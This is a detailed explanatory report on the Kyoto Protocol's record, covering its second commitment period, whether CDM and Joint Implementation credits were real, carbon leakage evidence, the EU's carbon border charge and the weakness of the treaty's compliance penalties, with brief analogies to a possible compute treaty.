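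| Nguyen and colleagues | Countries that had not yet ratified | 1990–2020 | 9% lower |

Another problem with all four comparisons is that Kyoto may have changed emissions in the countries without targets. Clean Development Mechanism projects were supposed to reduce those emissions, which would make the treaty look less effective than it was, while leakage would raise them and have the opposite effect. Comparing members with American states avoids the bias from the projects, since the US took no part in the mechanism, but not the bias from leakage.

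It seems plausible that the treaty cut members' emissions by a few per cent, or not at all. Even if it cut them by 7%, other causes would account for most of the 24% fall.

### The second period, 2013 to 2020

Governments agreed on a second round of targets in Doha in December 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused to take part. According to *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure* (Trio, 2024), a briefing for an environmental group, another 37 countries accepted targets, but Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later dropped out. The remaining 34 produced 11% of the world's emissions in 2012, and more than 85% of that came from the EU.

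The main dispute was over the surplus from the first period, which former communist countries wanted to keep the right to use. Morel and Shishlov estimated that countries could carry over up to 7 billion units, enough to reduce the promised 18% cut to only 10 or 11%. The Doha compromise let governments keep their spare AAUs but put them in a separate reserve. A country could draw on its reserve only if its emissions exceeded its official target, and the rules allowed very little trade in these units. Several governments promised not to buy any. EU law also prevented members from using the surplus to meet the EU's own 2020 goal, so about 70% of it was likely to go unused.

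Another Doha rule stopped countries from creating new hot air. No country could receive more allowances per year than its average annual emissions from 2008 to 2010. Ukraine had offered to emit 24% less than in 1990, but that target would have let its emissions rise 81% above their recent level. Under the new rule, its allowances covered only 42% of its 1990 emissions. Belarus and Kazakhstan had also offered targets more than a third above their recent emissions. All three objected, but the meeting adopted the amendment anyway. Their departure reduced membership, but their original offers would not have required them to cut emissions.

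The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the treaty's members. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso counted only 21 acceptances two years after Doha. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the eight-year period it covered, so governments spent that period working towards targets that were not yet in force.

Most emissions were still under the limit, because the EU emitted much less than its target allowed. The results below are from Trio and exclude forests and land. The figure for Australia's target is from Morel and Shishlov.

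| | Target, average for 2013–2020 compared with the base year | Result before trading |
|---|---|---|
| EU, United Kingdom and Iceland | −20% | −28% |
| Australia | −0.5% | −5% |
| Liechtenstein | −16% | −16% |
| Switzerland | −16% | −11% |
| Monaco | −22% | −15% |
| Norway | −16% | +1% |

Norway and Switzerland made up the difference with units from the trading mechanisms. The published totals for the group differ. The climate secretariat, UN Climate Change, first announced an average cut of 17% in *Kyoto Protocol Paves the Way for Greater Ambition under Paris Agreement* (2023). It raised the figure to 22% a year later, after the review had ended, in *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024). Trio reports a cut of over 25%. The lowest of these figures would be just short of the 18% goal, and the other two would be well past it.

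There is less evidence that the treaty caused these cuts than for the first period. The EU had already passed laws in 2009 to reduce its emissions by 2020, and its Doha target restated those reductions in Kyoto's terms. Trio points out that participants' emissions in 2020 were 28% below 1990, compared with 15% for industrialised countries that stayed out. But governments that already planned to cut emissions were the most likely to sign up. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect of the Doha amendment, although their data end in the year it took effect.

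### Did countries comply because the treaty asked for little?

Political scientists were arguing about what treaty compliance means before Kyoto existed. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states keep most of their treaty commitments, and that failures are often due to unclear rules or a lack of means. They concluded that treaties need good management more than penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply so often because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

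Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Any state can comply with a shallow treaty by carrying on as before. A deep treaty requires a state to give up something valuable, so the state gains more by cheating and the others must threaten a larger penalty to deter it. Perfect compliance with a treaty that has weak penalties may therefore mean only that governments avoided difficult promises.

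Much of Kyoto's record fits this argument. Russia and Ukraine could meet their targets without doing anything. The United States and Canada would have had to do a great deal to meet theirs, and both were outside the treaty by the end. According to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, Winkler, one of the sceptical economists, has written that members reached their combined target "more by coincidence" and that the goals were too conservative.

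Michael Grubb, the editor of the journal that published the compliance study, rejects the idea that Kyoto failed. In the press release, he called full compliance "highly significant" and said it raised expectations for the Paris Agreement. According to the research network Climate Strategies, an editorial in the same journal concluded that the treaty had a substantial impact in the countries that stayed in it.

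The low cost of compliance does not prove that the targets were shallow. Experts in 1997 expected the targets to cost four to ten times as much as they did, so governments thought they were accepting a real burden. Costs may have been lower partly because policies worked better than expected, but the recession and the surplus of units also reduced them.

Japan is probably the best example for the treaty's defenders. It had no surplus and no group of neighbours to share its target with, and the penalties for missing it were weak. Japanese buyers still acquired nearly 400 million units, which is hard to explain unless the commitment mattered to them. But Japan then refused a target for the second period. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom might have expected this from a country that had found its promise expensive to keep.

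## Did the credits that countries bought represent real cuts?

Japan held 172 million project credits at the end of 2013, and each one let it emit another tonne. World emissions stayed the same only if a project elsewhere had really cut a tonne for each credit. Most researchers who have checked think a large share of the projects did not, although some kinds did far better than others.

### A baseline nobody can observe

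Project developers calculate credits by subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Suppose a wind farm in India generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and is assumed to replace electricity from plants that emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The baseline is 90,000 tonnes a year, and the farm itself emits almost nothing, so it earns 90,000 credits a year. If those plants actually emit only 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 10,000 of the credits don't represent real cuts. If the investor would have built the farm anyway, the same is true of all 90,000.

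The Clean Development Mechanism therefore required developers to prove additionality. They usually argued that the project would lose money without credits, or that some other obstacle would have stopped it. But a developer knows its own costs and plans much better than a regulator. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, considers this a general problem with crediting that better rules can reduce but not remove.

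Unlike buyers in most markets, the buyer of a credit had no reason to check its quality, because a false credit covered a tonne of emissions just as well as a real one. A generous baseline gave the seller more credits to sell and made them cheaper for the buyer. The host government got the investment and, if it had no cap, gave up nothing. Developers chose and paid the auditors who checked their projects. That left the mechanism's executive board to prevent inflated baselines across thousands of projects.

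When a credit doesn't represent a real cut, the extra emissions harm everyone else. Suppose a country with a limit of 100 tonnes buys ten credits, each worth one tonne, from a country that has no limit and emits 50 tonnes. The buyer may now emit 110 tonnes, so if the seller still emits 50, the two countries together can emit 160 tonnes instead of 150.

| | Buyer emits | Host emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
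| No credits | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Ten real credits | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Ten false credits | 110 | 50 | 160 |

Each false credit adds one tonne, so if four of the ten were real, the total would be 156. This assumes that the buyer would otherwise have cut its own emissions. Plenty of hot air was for sale under Kyoto, and if the buyer would have bought that instead, the false credits made no difference to the total.

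### HFC-23

The most notorious credits came from factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon, and produce a waste gas called HFC-23 in the process. Kyoto's conversion rates counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory in China or India could earn 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned. Burning a tonne cost about €2,300, or roughly €0.20 per credit. At a credit price of €10, the factory could sell those credits for €117,000.

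Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford University, estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that these projects would earn €4.7 billion from credits by 2012. Paying the factories directly to capture and destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million.

Factories typically produced about three tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. Each tonne of refrigerant therefore earned 351 credits, worth €3,510 at the same price, which was more than the refrigerant sold for. A factory could profit from making refrigerant that nobody wanted, or from running the process inefficiently so that it produced more HFC-23.

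The executive board tried to prevent this. It gave credits only to factories that were already running in the early 2000s, limited the amount of refrigerant that counted, and capped the waste rate at 3%. But a well-run factory could get closer to 1%, so factories could still earn credits for waste gas they could have avoided producing. Lambert Schneider, a researcher who studied the projects' records, found that some factories produced less waste gas in periods when they could not earn credits for it. The board lowered the cap to 1% in 2011.

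The same year, the EU, the main buyer, adopted a ban on using HFC-23 credits in its carbon market. The ban also covered credits for cutting nitrous oxide from factories that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, and took full effect in the spring of 2013.

Some Russian factories earned Joint Implementation credits by destroying HFC-23 and SF6, two powerful greenhouse gases. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that all of these factories increased their waste gas to record levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

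Most HFC-23 credits seem to have represented real cuts, because few factories had any other reason to destroy the gas. But buyers paid around fifty times what the cuts cost, and some of the money rewarded factories for making the gas just to burn it. Requiring factories to destroy the gas is much cheaper, and in 2016 governments agreed to require this in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

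A compute treaty could create a similar temptation if it paid countries outside the cap to cancel data centres. Companies might then draw up plans for data centres they never meant to build.

### How many credits were real?

In a study for the European Commission, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) assessed whether credits brought in enough money to change investors' decisions on the main types of project, and whether the rules set realistic baselines. They concluded that 85% of the projects, and 73% of the potential supply of credits from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent additional cuts of the claimed size.

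Wind farms did badly on this test. The farm in the example could sell its electricity for about €5 million a year at €50 per megawatt-hour. At €5 each, its credits would add €450,000, or 9%. At €0.50, closer to the market price after 2012, they would add less than 1%, which probably persuaded few investors to build a wind farm. An HFC-23 incinerator, by contrast, has no income except from credits. *Quantitative Assessment of Certified Emission Reductions from Non-additional CDM projects* (Kuriyama and Koakutsu, 2016) also notes that most doubts in earlier research concerned the power sector, including wind, hydropower and waste heat.

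Cames and colleagues judged whether projects were likely to be additional, but did not measure what would have happened without them. Their 73% also applies to credits available after Kyoto's first period. Industrial gases supplied a large share of the earlier credits, so the countries that bought those may have got somewhat more real cuts per credit.

*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Indian wind farms that received credits would have been built without them. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the researchers collected details of 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits. They looked for credited farms that should have been more profitable than competitors built without credits. If investors were willing to build the less profitable farm without credits, they would probably have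 built the more profitable one without them too. By this test, at least 52% of the approved credits went to farms that investors would very likely have built anyway.

The figure is meant as a minimum because the method catches only the obvious cases. It leaves out a credited farm that was better in one respect and worse in another, even if that farm needed no help. The figure could still be too high if some credited farms had problems that the data do not show, such as a land dispute.

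An estimate from the London School of Economics is that the whole mechanism may have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if the same rate applied everywhere. This figure is probably far too high. The mechanism has issued fewer than 3 billion credits, so the estimate must include credits that projects were expected to earn but never received. It also assumes that every project is like an Indian wind farm.

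The broadest assessment is *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), by Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues. It combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar projects that had received no credits. The credited projects had issued almost a billion credits, about a fifth of the world total. Less than 16% of the projects' credits represented real cuts.

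| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6 | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant cut |
| Improved forest management | No significant cut |

The 16% covers more than Kyoto credits. Probst and colleagues also included credits from voluntary markets, where companies buy them without any legal obligation, and from projects to prevent deforestation, which the Clean Development Mechanism never accepted. But the Mechanism's wind farms and cookstoves were much like those in the study.

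These credits did limited damage in Kyoto's first period because countries did not use that many of them. The mechanism supplied 0.3 gigatonnes of credits a year. If half of those did not represent real cuts, the treaty's limits were 0.15 gigatonnes a year looser than they looked. If 84% did not, the limits were about 0.25 gigatonnes a year looser. By comparison, hot air loosened them by 2.2 gigatonnes.

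### Why Joint Implementation failed too

False credits from Joint Implementation should not have raised total emissions, because the host country gave up one of its own allowances for each credit it issued. A host with 100 allowances that emits 100 tonnes and issues ten false credits is left with 90 allowances, so it must cut ten more tonnes or buy ten units from someone else.

Surplus allowances, known as hot air, removed that safeguard. If the same host emits only 60 tonnes, it can issue the ten credits and still have 30 allowances left. The buyer then emits ten more tonnes without anyone emitting less. Some hosts could also approve their own projects, so the decision was often made by the governments with the least reason to be careful.

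Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined a random sample of 60 projects and looked more closely at the six largest project types. They judged that about three-quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts. Only one of the six types, destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid factories, was of high quality overall. Ukraine's biggest project type earned credits for clearing heaps of coal waste that would supposedly have caught fire otherwise.

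Zhezherin said that in 2011 and 2012 Russia and Ukraine registered many projects that had started long before and clearly did not depend on credits. He told the BBC, "This was like printing money," according to The Christian Science Monitor.

By March 2015 host countries had issued almost 872 million Joint Implementation credits. Kollmuss and colleagues estimated that these credits may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. That estimate holds only if the host countries' spare allowances would otherwise have gone unused, which seems likely for most of them. Few governments wanted to buy the spare allowances directly, and the EU's carbon market did not let companies use allowances from Russia or Ukraine. But it did accept Joint Implementation credits, so converting the allowances into credits gave them access to a large market.

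### What the credits paid for

Defenders of the Clean Development Mechanism point out it did more than produce credits. The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA), an industry group, wrote to Cames and Harthan that the mechanism's benefits had "far outweighed its shortcomings" and that it had steadily improved. IETA (2017) also stressed how much people had learned from running it.

The Clean Development Mechanism registered nearly 8,000 projects in more than 100 countries, many of which had little experience of measuring industrial emissions. Governments set up offices to approve projects, and local engineers and auditors learned to monitor them. China later used many of the same methods in its own credit scheme. A 2% levy on credits also raised money to help poor countries adapt to climate change.

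NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015), which drew on a survey of 1,310 projects, found that some kept cutting emissions after the credit price collapsed but stopped claiming credits. Those cuts were a net gain for the climate, since no buyer could use them to emit more. But they don't show that the projects were additional, because a wind farm will keep running once it is built, whether or not credits were the reason for building it.

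The stronger objection is that none of these benefits require the buyer to emit more. A rich country could pay for cookstoves or training abroad and still meet its target at home. It would probably pay for less, however, because companies were willing to spend the money in order to gain the right to emit. Malte Toetzke, a researcher on the 2024 assessment, would keep credits but restrict them to projects that are hard to finance otherwise. In a statement from his university, TUM (2024), he argued that this would raise the price of credits and push companies to cut more of their own emissions.

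### The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a successor, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, run by a Supervisory Body that approves methods and issues credits. Its rules respond to many of the criticisms above:

- Baselines must be lower than a simple forecast of emissions and become stricter over time. The Supervisory Body's chair said in 2025 that this would keep crediting in line with ["a pathway to net neutrality"](Energy Connects).

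- Developers can use a new investment test to show that a project would not be viable without credits. Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* describes it as part of the package that came with the first approved method, for landfill gas.
- The mechanism cancels at least 2% of new credits so that world emissions fall slightly with each sale, and sends another 5% to a fund for adaptation.

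Nearly every country now has a target under the Paris Agreement, so the new mechanism resembles Joint Implementation more than the Clean Development Mechanism. A host that authorises another country to use a credit must add the tonne it represents back to its own emissions account. As with Joint Implementation, this protects the climate only if the host's target is tight, and each country now chooses its own target.

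The Supervisory Body approved the first credits in February 2026, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar with South Korean backing. Korean companies can use some of the credits in South Korea's carbon market, and Myanmar keeps the rest for its own target. UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that the project received about 40% fewer credits than it would have under the old rules.

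That may not be enough. If 11 of every 100 cookstove credits were real under older rules, as Probst and colleagues found on average, issuing 60 instead of 100 raises the real share only to about 18%. This project could be better than average, but at least 130 organisations asked the Supervisory Body in October to suspend the project's credits and order an independent investigation. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) says that the claimed cuts may be substantially overstated, and that verification is doubtful in a country at war since the coup of 2021. The coalition campaigns against carbon markets, but its point about verification is fair, because auditors cannot easily visit homes in a war zone.

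The market is still tiny. More than 165 projects from the old mechanism have their host country's approval to move to the new one, but the *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2026), from July, counted only 24 approved transfers and one completed issue of credits. The Supervisory Body spent $8.4 million in the first half of the year and took in $352,000. The *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) records that later in July the body adopted a method for renewable electricity but sent a new cookstove method back to its experts. One open question was how to treat places where some households already own equally efficient stoves, which is the old problem of additionality.

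The Clean Development Mechanism closes at the end of 2026, according to Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026). The EU has kept international credits out of its carbon market since 2020 but now plans to accept some again, which may increase demand for credits from the mechanism's successor. CEPS's *The EU has given itself six years* (2026) reports that international credits could cover up to 5% of the EU's 2040 target.

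## Did emissions move to countries without targets?

Even if a country never buys a credit, cutting its own emissions can raise emissions abroad, an effect called leakage. One well-known study found that leakage cancelled out all the emissions cuts Kyoto's members had made at home, but most studies of the EU's carbon market have found little or no leakage.

### How emissions move

A company may shift production out of a country with an emissions limit, either by producing more at its existing foreign plants or by building its next plant abroad. Production can also shift without any company moving, if customers switch to foreign suppliers.

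Emissions can also move to other countries through fuel prices. When capped countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and other countries can afford to burn more. A cap on compute could shift compute use to non-members in a similar way, because members would buy fewer AI chips, which might make chips cheaper for everyone else.

Cleaner technology can instead lower emissions abroad. A company that develops a more efficient furnace for its European plants may install it in Asia too. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) models how this effect could depend on the carbon price. At a low price, new technology may not be worth the investment, so the company only shifts a little production. At a higher price it invests, and its emissions abroad may fall as well. If the price rises further, so much production leaves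 Europe that the company has less reason to invest, and emissions abroad rise again.

The usual measure is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the agreement ÷ cut in emissions inside it

Suppose a limit leads a country's steelworks to produce less, which cuts their emissions by 2 million tonnes. Foreign plants replace half of the missing steel and emit 1.5 times as much for each tonne they make. Their emissions rise by 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 million tonnes, so the leakage rate is 75% and world emissions fall by only 0.5 million tonnes. If foreign plants replaced all of the steel, their emissions would rise by 3 million tonnes. The leakage rate would be 150%, and world emissions would rise by 1 million tonnes.

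Before there were results to study, economists used models of the world economy to forecast leakage. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) cites forecasts that mostly lie between 5 and 40%, though one reaches 130%. Other models predict a negative rate because clean technology spreads. These forecasts show that leakage is possible, but they vary too much to give a good estimate of its size.

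### Kyoto and the carbon footprint

Kyoto counts the emissions produced inside a country's borders. A country that closes its steelworks and imports the same steel gets closer to its target, although its people use as much steel as before. To allow for this, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, also looked at what each country consumes:

carbon footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making its imports − emissions from making its exports

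Researchers calculated carbon footprints from 1995 to 2007 for 40 countries, which produced over 80% of the world's carbon dioxide. They used input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, so that they could count, for example, the coal that a power station burned to supply a factory that made parts for an exported car. Emissions from making traded goods grew from 16% of the total in 1995 to 21% in 2007. In 2007, Switzerland's net imports accounted for more emissions than the country itself produced.

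The study compared each country's average for 1997–2000 with its average for 2004–2007, leaving out the years in which most members ratified the treaty. Emissions per person grew by 4% in countries with targets and by 20% in countries without them. But governments that expected slow growth in emissions may have been more willing to accept a target, so the treaty may not explain the difference.

Aichele and Felbermayr dealt with this by using an instrument, a variable that helps predict whether a country accepted a target but has no other connection with its emissions. Their main instrument was membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. In *What a Difference Kyoto Made* (2011), they argue that the court's treaty and Kyoto both raised fears about national sovereignty, so governments that accepted one were more likely to accept the other.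 Members of the court were about 44 percentage points more likely to have a Kyoto target. The court does not regulate factories or power stations, so any link between membership and emissions should come from Kyoto.

They added two more instruments. One was whether large countries nearby had joined the court, and the other was the country's earlier population growth, since countries with fast-growing populations were less likely to accept a target. Their preferred estimates are:

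| | Effect of having a Kyoto target |
|---|---|
| Domestic emissions | 7% lower |
| Carbon footprint | No significant change (estimate: 6% higher) |
| Net carbon imports, as a share of domestic emissions | 14 percentage points higher |

With fewer control variables, the estimated cut in domestic emissions is 8%. Either way, members seem to have imported what they stopped producing. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions, which implies a leakage rate of about 100% or more.

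### How good is the instrument?

The two court variables alone do not predict the treaty well enough to be a good instrument. Economists measure this with the F-statistic, which should normally be at least 10. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* reports an F-statistic of 4.33 with only the court variables and 36 with population growth added. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from population growth, which is harder to separate from emissions. A country whose population grew slowly in the 1990s will have more old people and may build fewer homes ten years later, and both could affect its emissions per person.

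Court membership might also be linked to emissions in another way. A government that joins the court probably favours international cooperation in general, and might have taxed fuel or subsidised wind power even without Kyoto. The study controls for EU membership and the number of other environmental treaties a country has ratified, but these may not capture every such difference. A statistical check found no conflict between the instruments in the main estimates, but this is only mildly reassuring because the check cannot detect a flaw they all share. It did find a problem with the estimate for carbon imports when the researchers used annual data.

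The results also depend on a small sample, with one change for each of 40 countries. Without the eight former communist countries, the cut in domestic emissions disappears and members' footprints appear to rise by 12%. A treaty that did not cut domestic emissions seems unlikely to have caused that rise, so the comparison probably reflects some other difference between members and non-members.

China is the most likely source of such a difference. It joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) at the end of 2001, just before most Kyoto members ratified the protocol, and its exports then grew very quickly. Aichele and Felbermayr got similar results when they dropped China from the comparison, but Chinese goods still counted in the other countries' imports. If countries with targets increased their purchases from China faster than other countries did, for reasons unrelated to Kyoto, Aichele and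 Felbermayr would have attributed the extra imports to the protocol.

The timing also makes a large effect of the treaty less plausible. The data end in 2007, before Kyoto's emission limits took effect, and the EU's carbon market had opened only in 2005. Companies may have moved early because they expected limits, but few faced a high carbon price at the time.

### A second test, using trade between pairs of countries

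The 2015 study covers trade between the same 40 countries in 12 industries. Instead of using the court, it controls for anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given year, such as China's export boom. It then tests whether a country with a target imported more carbon from countries without one than the rest of its trade would suggest.

Aichele and Felbermayr estimate that having a Kyoto target increased the carbon emitted in making a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%, and made those imports about 3% more carbon-intensive. The effect was significant in eight of the 12 industries and was especially large in basic metals and paper. The estimated increase in carbon imports was smaller, at 2%, when they looked at changes from one year to the next, and 3% when they left out China and the former communist countries.

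The 2015 study's figures suggest much less leakage than the 2012 study found, although they are not leakage rates, because the study did not measure how much members cut at home. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes, and making the goods it buys from countries without targets emits another 15. The 2015 study's 8% increase in emissions from making those goods would add 1.2 tonnes, while the 2012 study's rise of 14 percentage points in net carbon imports would add about 14. Counting lost exports would narrow the gap, and the 2015 study found larger effects when it did not separate the industries, but the gap would still be wide. It seems likely that Kyoto caused some leakage, but much less likely that leakage cancelled out the whole cut.

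### The EU's carbon market

If limits drive production abroad, the effect should be easiest to find among companies that have to hold an allowance for every tonne they emit. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, combined international trade data with records from the EU carbon market to test whether industries with higher carbon costs had imported more or exported less. They used four measures of how strict the rules were for each industry and found no evidence of leakage with any of them.

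Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014. Multinationals should find it easiest to move production because they already have plants in several regions. Of these companies, 261 owned at least one plant covered by the EU market. The companies had reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects such data for investors. If the market had caused leakage, the share of emissions in Europe should have fallen faster in the 261 companies than in the others.

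Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the covered companies cut their European emissions by about 9% compared with companies that were not covered, and that their emissions elsewhere did not change significantly. A study can miss a small effect, but in the full sample the researchers could rule out that more than about 14% of the European cuts had moved abroad.

That limit applies only to leakage within a company. If a European steelmaker lost customers to an unrelated Indian one, the shift would not show up in this study, though it should have shown up in Naegele and Zaklan's. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also mention some evidence to the contrary. Italian companies in the carbon market opened slightly more subsidiaries abroad, and German ones, mainly those with little heavy equipment to leave behind, invested more abroad.

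### Why the results differ

The most obvious explanation for the lack of leakage in Europe is that allowances were cheap. The price fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace emits roughly two tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €10 an allowance, that added at most €20 to the cost of a tonne of steel, too little to justify closing a steelworks and building another overseas.

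Most manufacturers paid even less, because governments gave them free allowances if their industry seemed likely to move. CE Delft (2021) reports that 60% of industrial sectors qualified by the end of 2009, and that these produced 95% of emissions. The studies therefore show that a low carbon price combined with free allowances caused little leakage, but not what would happen if companies had to pay €80 for every tonne. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a survey of about 800 manufacturers in which companies in the market were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations in response to future carbon prices.

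The two groups of studies also measure different things. A Kyoto target could lead to fuel taxes, efficiency rules and many other policies besides carbon trading. If those policies pushed production abroad, the shift might not show up in a comparison of companies inside and outside the carbon market, because the policies applied to both. Even so, governments would have needed very costly policies before 2008 to move as much production as the 2012 study implies.

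None of these studies can detect leakage through fuel prices. A lower world oil price affects every country and company, so comparing them with one another does not reveal this leakage. The models are still the main evidence for it.

### Free allowances tied to output

Free allowances discourage leakage only if a company loses them when it produces less. A steel company that keeps them regardless can close its plant, sell the allowances and import steel instead. One remedy is output-based allocation, which Monjon and Quirion (2010) define in *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS* as giving out free allowances in proportion to current production.

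Suppose allowances cost €80 each, a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and the government gives it 1.6 free allowances for each tonne of steel it makes. It has to buy the remaining 0.4, which costs €32 per tonne of steel instead of €160. The steelworks still has a good reason to cut emissions, because each tonne it avoids saves €80.

With free allowances, the price of steel may rise by only €32 a tonne, so builders are less likely to cut back on it or switch to timber. For every tonne of steel, the government also gives away €128 worth of allowances it could have sold. If the total cap stays the same, other industries have to make the cuts that steel does not.

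### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's other remedy is the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU created it to replace free allowances, according to *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026), a report for the campaign group Sandbag.

Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of emissions, at a price that follows the EU's carbon market. The price was €82.32 in the third quarter of 2026 (Crane 2026, *SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*). The charge is reduced to match the free allowances that European producers still receive. At €80, an importer of the steel in the example would owe about €32 per tonne of steel, the same as the European steelworks pays. If free allowances ended, both would pay €160, and customers would face the full carbon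 cost wherever they bought their steel.

The charge does not help European companies sell abroad, where their competitors may pay nothing for carbon. A foreign producer can also send steel from its cleanest plant to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting any emissions. The charge does nothing about fuel prices, and it depends on reliable data from factories that the EU does not regulate.

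The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but importers have not yet had to pay. Sales of certificates for 2026 imports begin on 1 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). In November the Commission set rules for deducting carbon prices that producers have paid in their own countries. The rules explicitly recognise Turkey's new carbon market (Haas 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

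On 1 December the EU's governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen its carbon border charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Neder (2026) reports in *EU ETS amendments* that two proposals to reform the carbon market would slow the move away from free allowances by giving industry more of them. One is the Commission's July plan, and the other is a draft by Peter Liese, who leads the European Parliament's work on the reform. The United Kingdom plans its own border charge for 2027, and its first published rates are much lower than the EU's, according to Silva (2026) in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*.

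Many of the EU's trading partners object. Russia has taken the dispute to the WTO, which set up a panel on 25 September to decide whether the charge breaks trade rules (Garg, 2026, *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*). In August, environment ministers from the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, rejected such charges as trade barriers (Choubey, 2026, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*).

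Developing countries' main complaint is that the EU's carbon charge on imports is unfair. The EU set the charge on its own, and it applies a European carbon price to countries that are poorer and industrialised later. Small companies may struggle even if their products are fairly clean. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes small Indian steel exporters facing new reporting costs and weaker demand from Europe.

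The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) argues that countries with cheap renewable electricity could attract heavy industry and gain an advantage in the European market. But they need affordable capital to build clean factories, and many of the countries that object most strongly to the mechanism lack it. Exporting countries can also charge for carbon themselves and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

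## What happened to countries that broke Kyoto's rules or left?

The Kyoto Protocol had no border charge and no fines. If a member broke the rules, the Compliance Committee could stop it from trading allowances and reduce its future allowances. The committee got several countries to correct faulty emissions records. It had no power over the United States, which never joined, and it lost its power over Canada, which left before its final emissions accounting was due.

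### The Compliance Committee

The committee had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and could warn a country that seemed likely to miss its target. The enforcement branch decided whether a country with a target had broken the rules on emissions, reporting or trading. Its decisions needed a three-quarters majority, including a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

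A country that still lacked units when the final trading period ended faced three sanctions, according to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*:

- It had to submit a plan for getting back within its limit.
- It could not sell units until the branch restored its right to do so.
- It lost 1.3 units from its next allocation for every tonne of excess emissions.

For faulty records, the branch could demand a plan and suspend the country from all three trading mechanisms. When the committee started work in 2006, Klaus Toepfer, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said it gave the treaty "teeth" (UN News' *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases*).

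### Why the deduction was weak

If a country emits 10 million tonnes more than its units cover, it loses 13 million units in the next period. Over five years, the extra 30% is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year on borrowed units, which is a weak deterrent. If the country also misses its next target, it can put off the debt again, and the original 10 million units become 16.9 million.

The deduction also depends on the next target already being set. Suppose the country emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and the next period lasts five years. A target of 80% would give it 400 million units. If it negotiates that target after exceeding its first limit, it can hold out for 82.6%, and the extra 13 million units would cancel the penalty.

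| Next target | Units before the deduction | Units after losing 13 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, already fixed | 400 million | 387 million |
| 82.6%, negotiated after the breach | 413 million | 400 million |
| None, because the country has left or refused a target | None | Nothing to deduct from |

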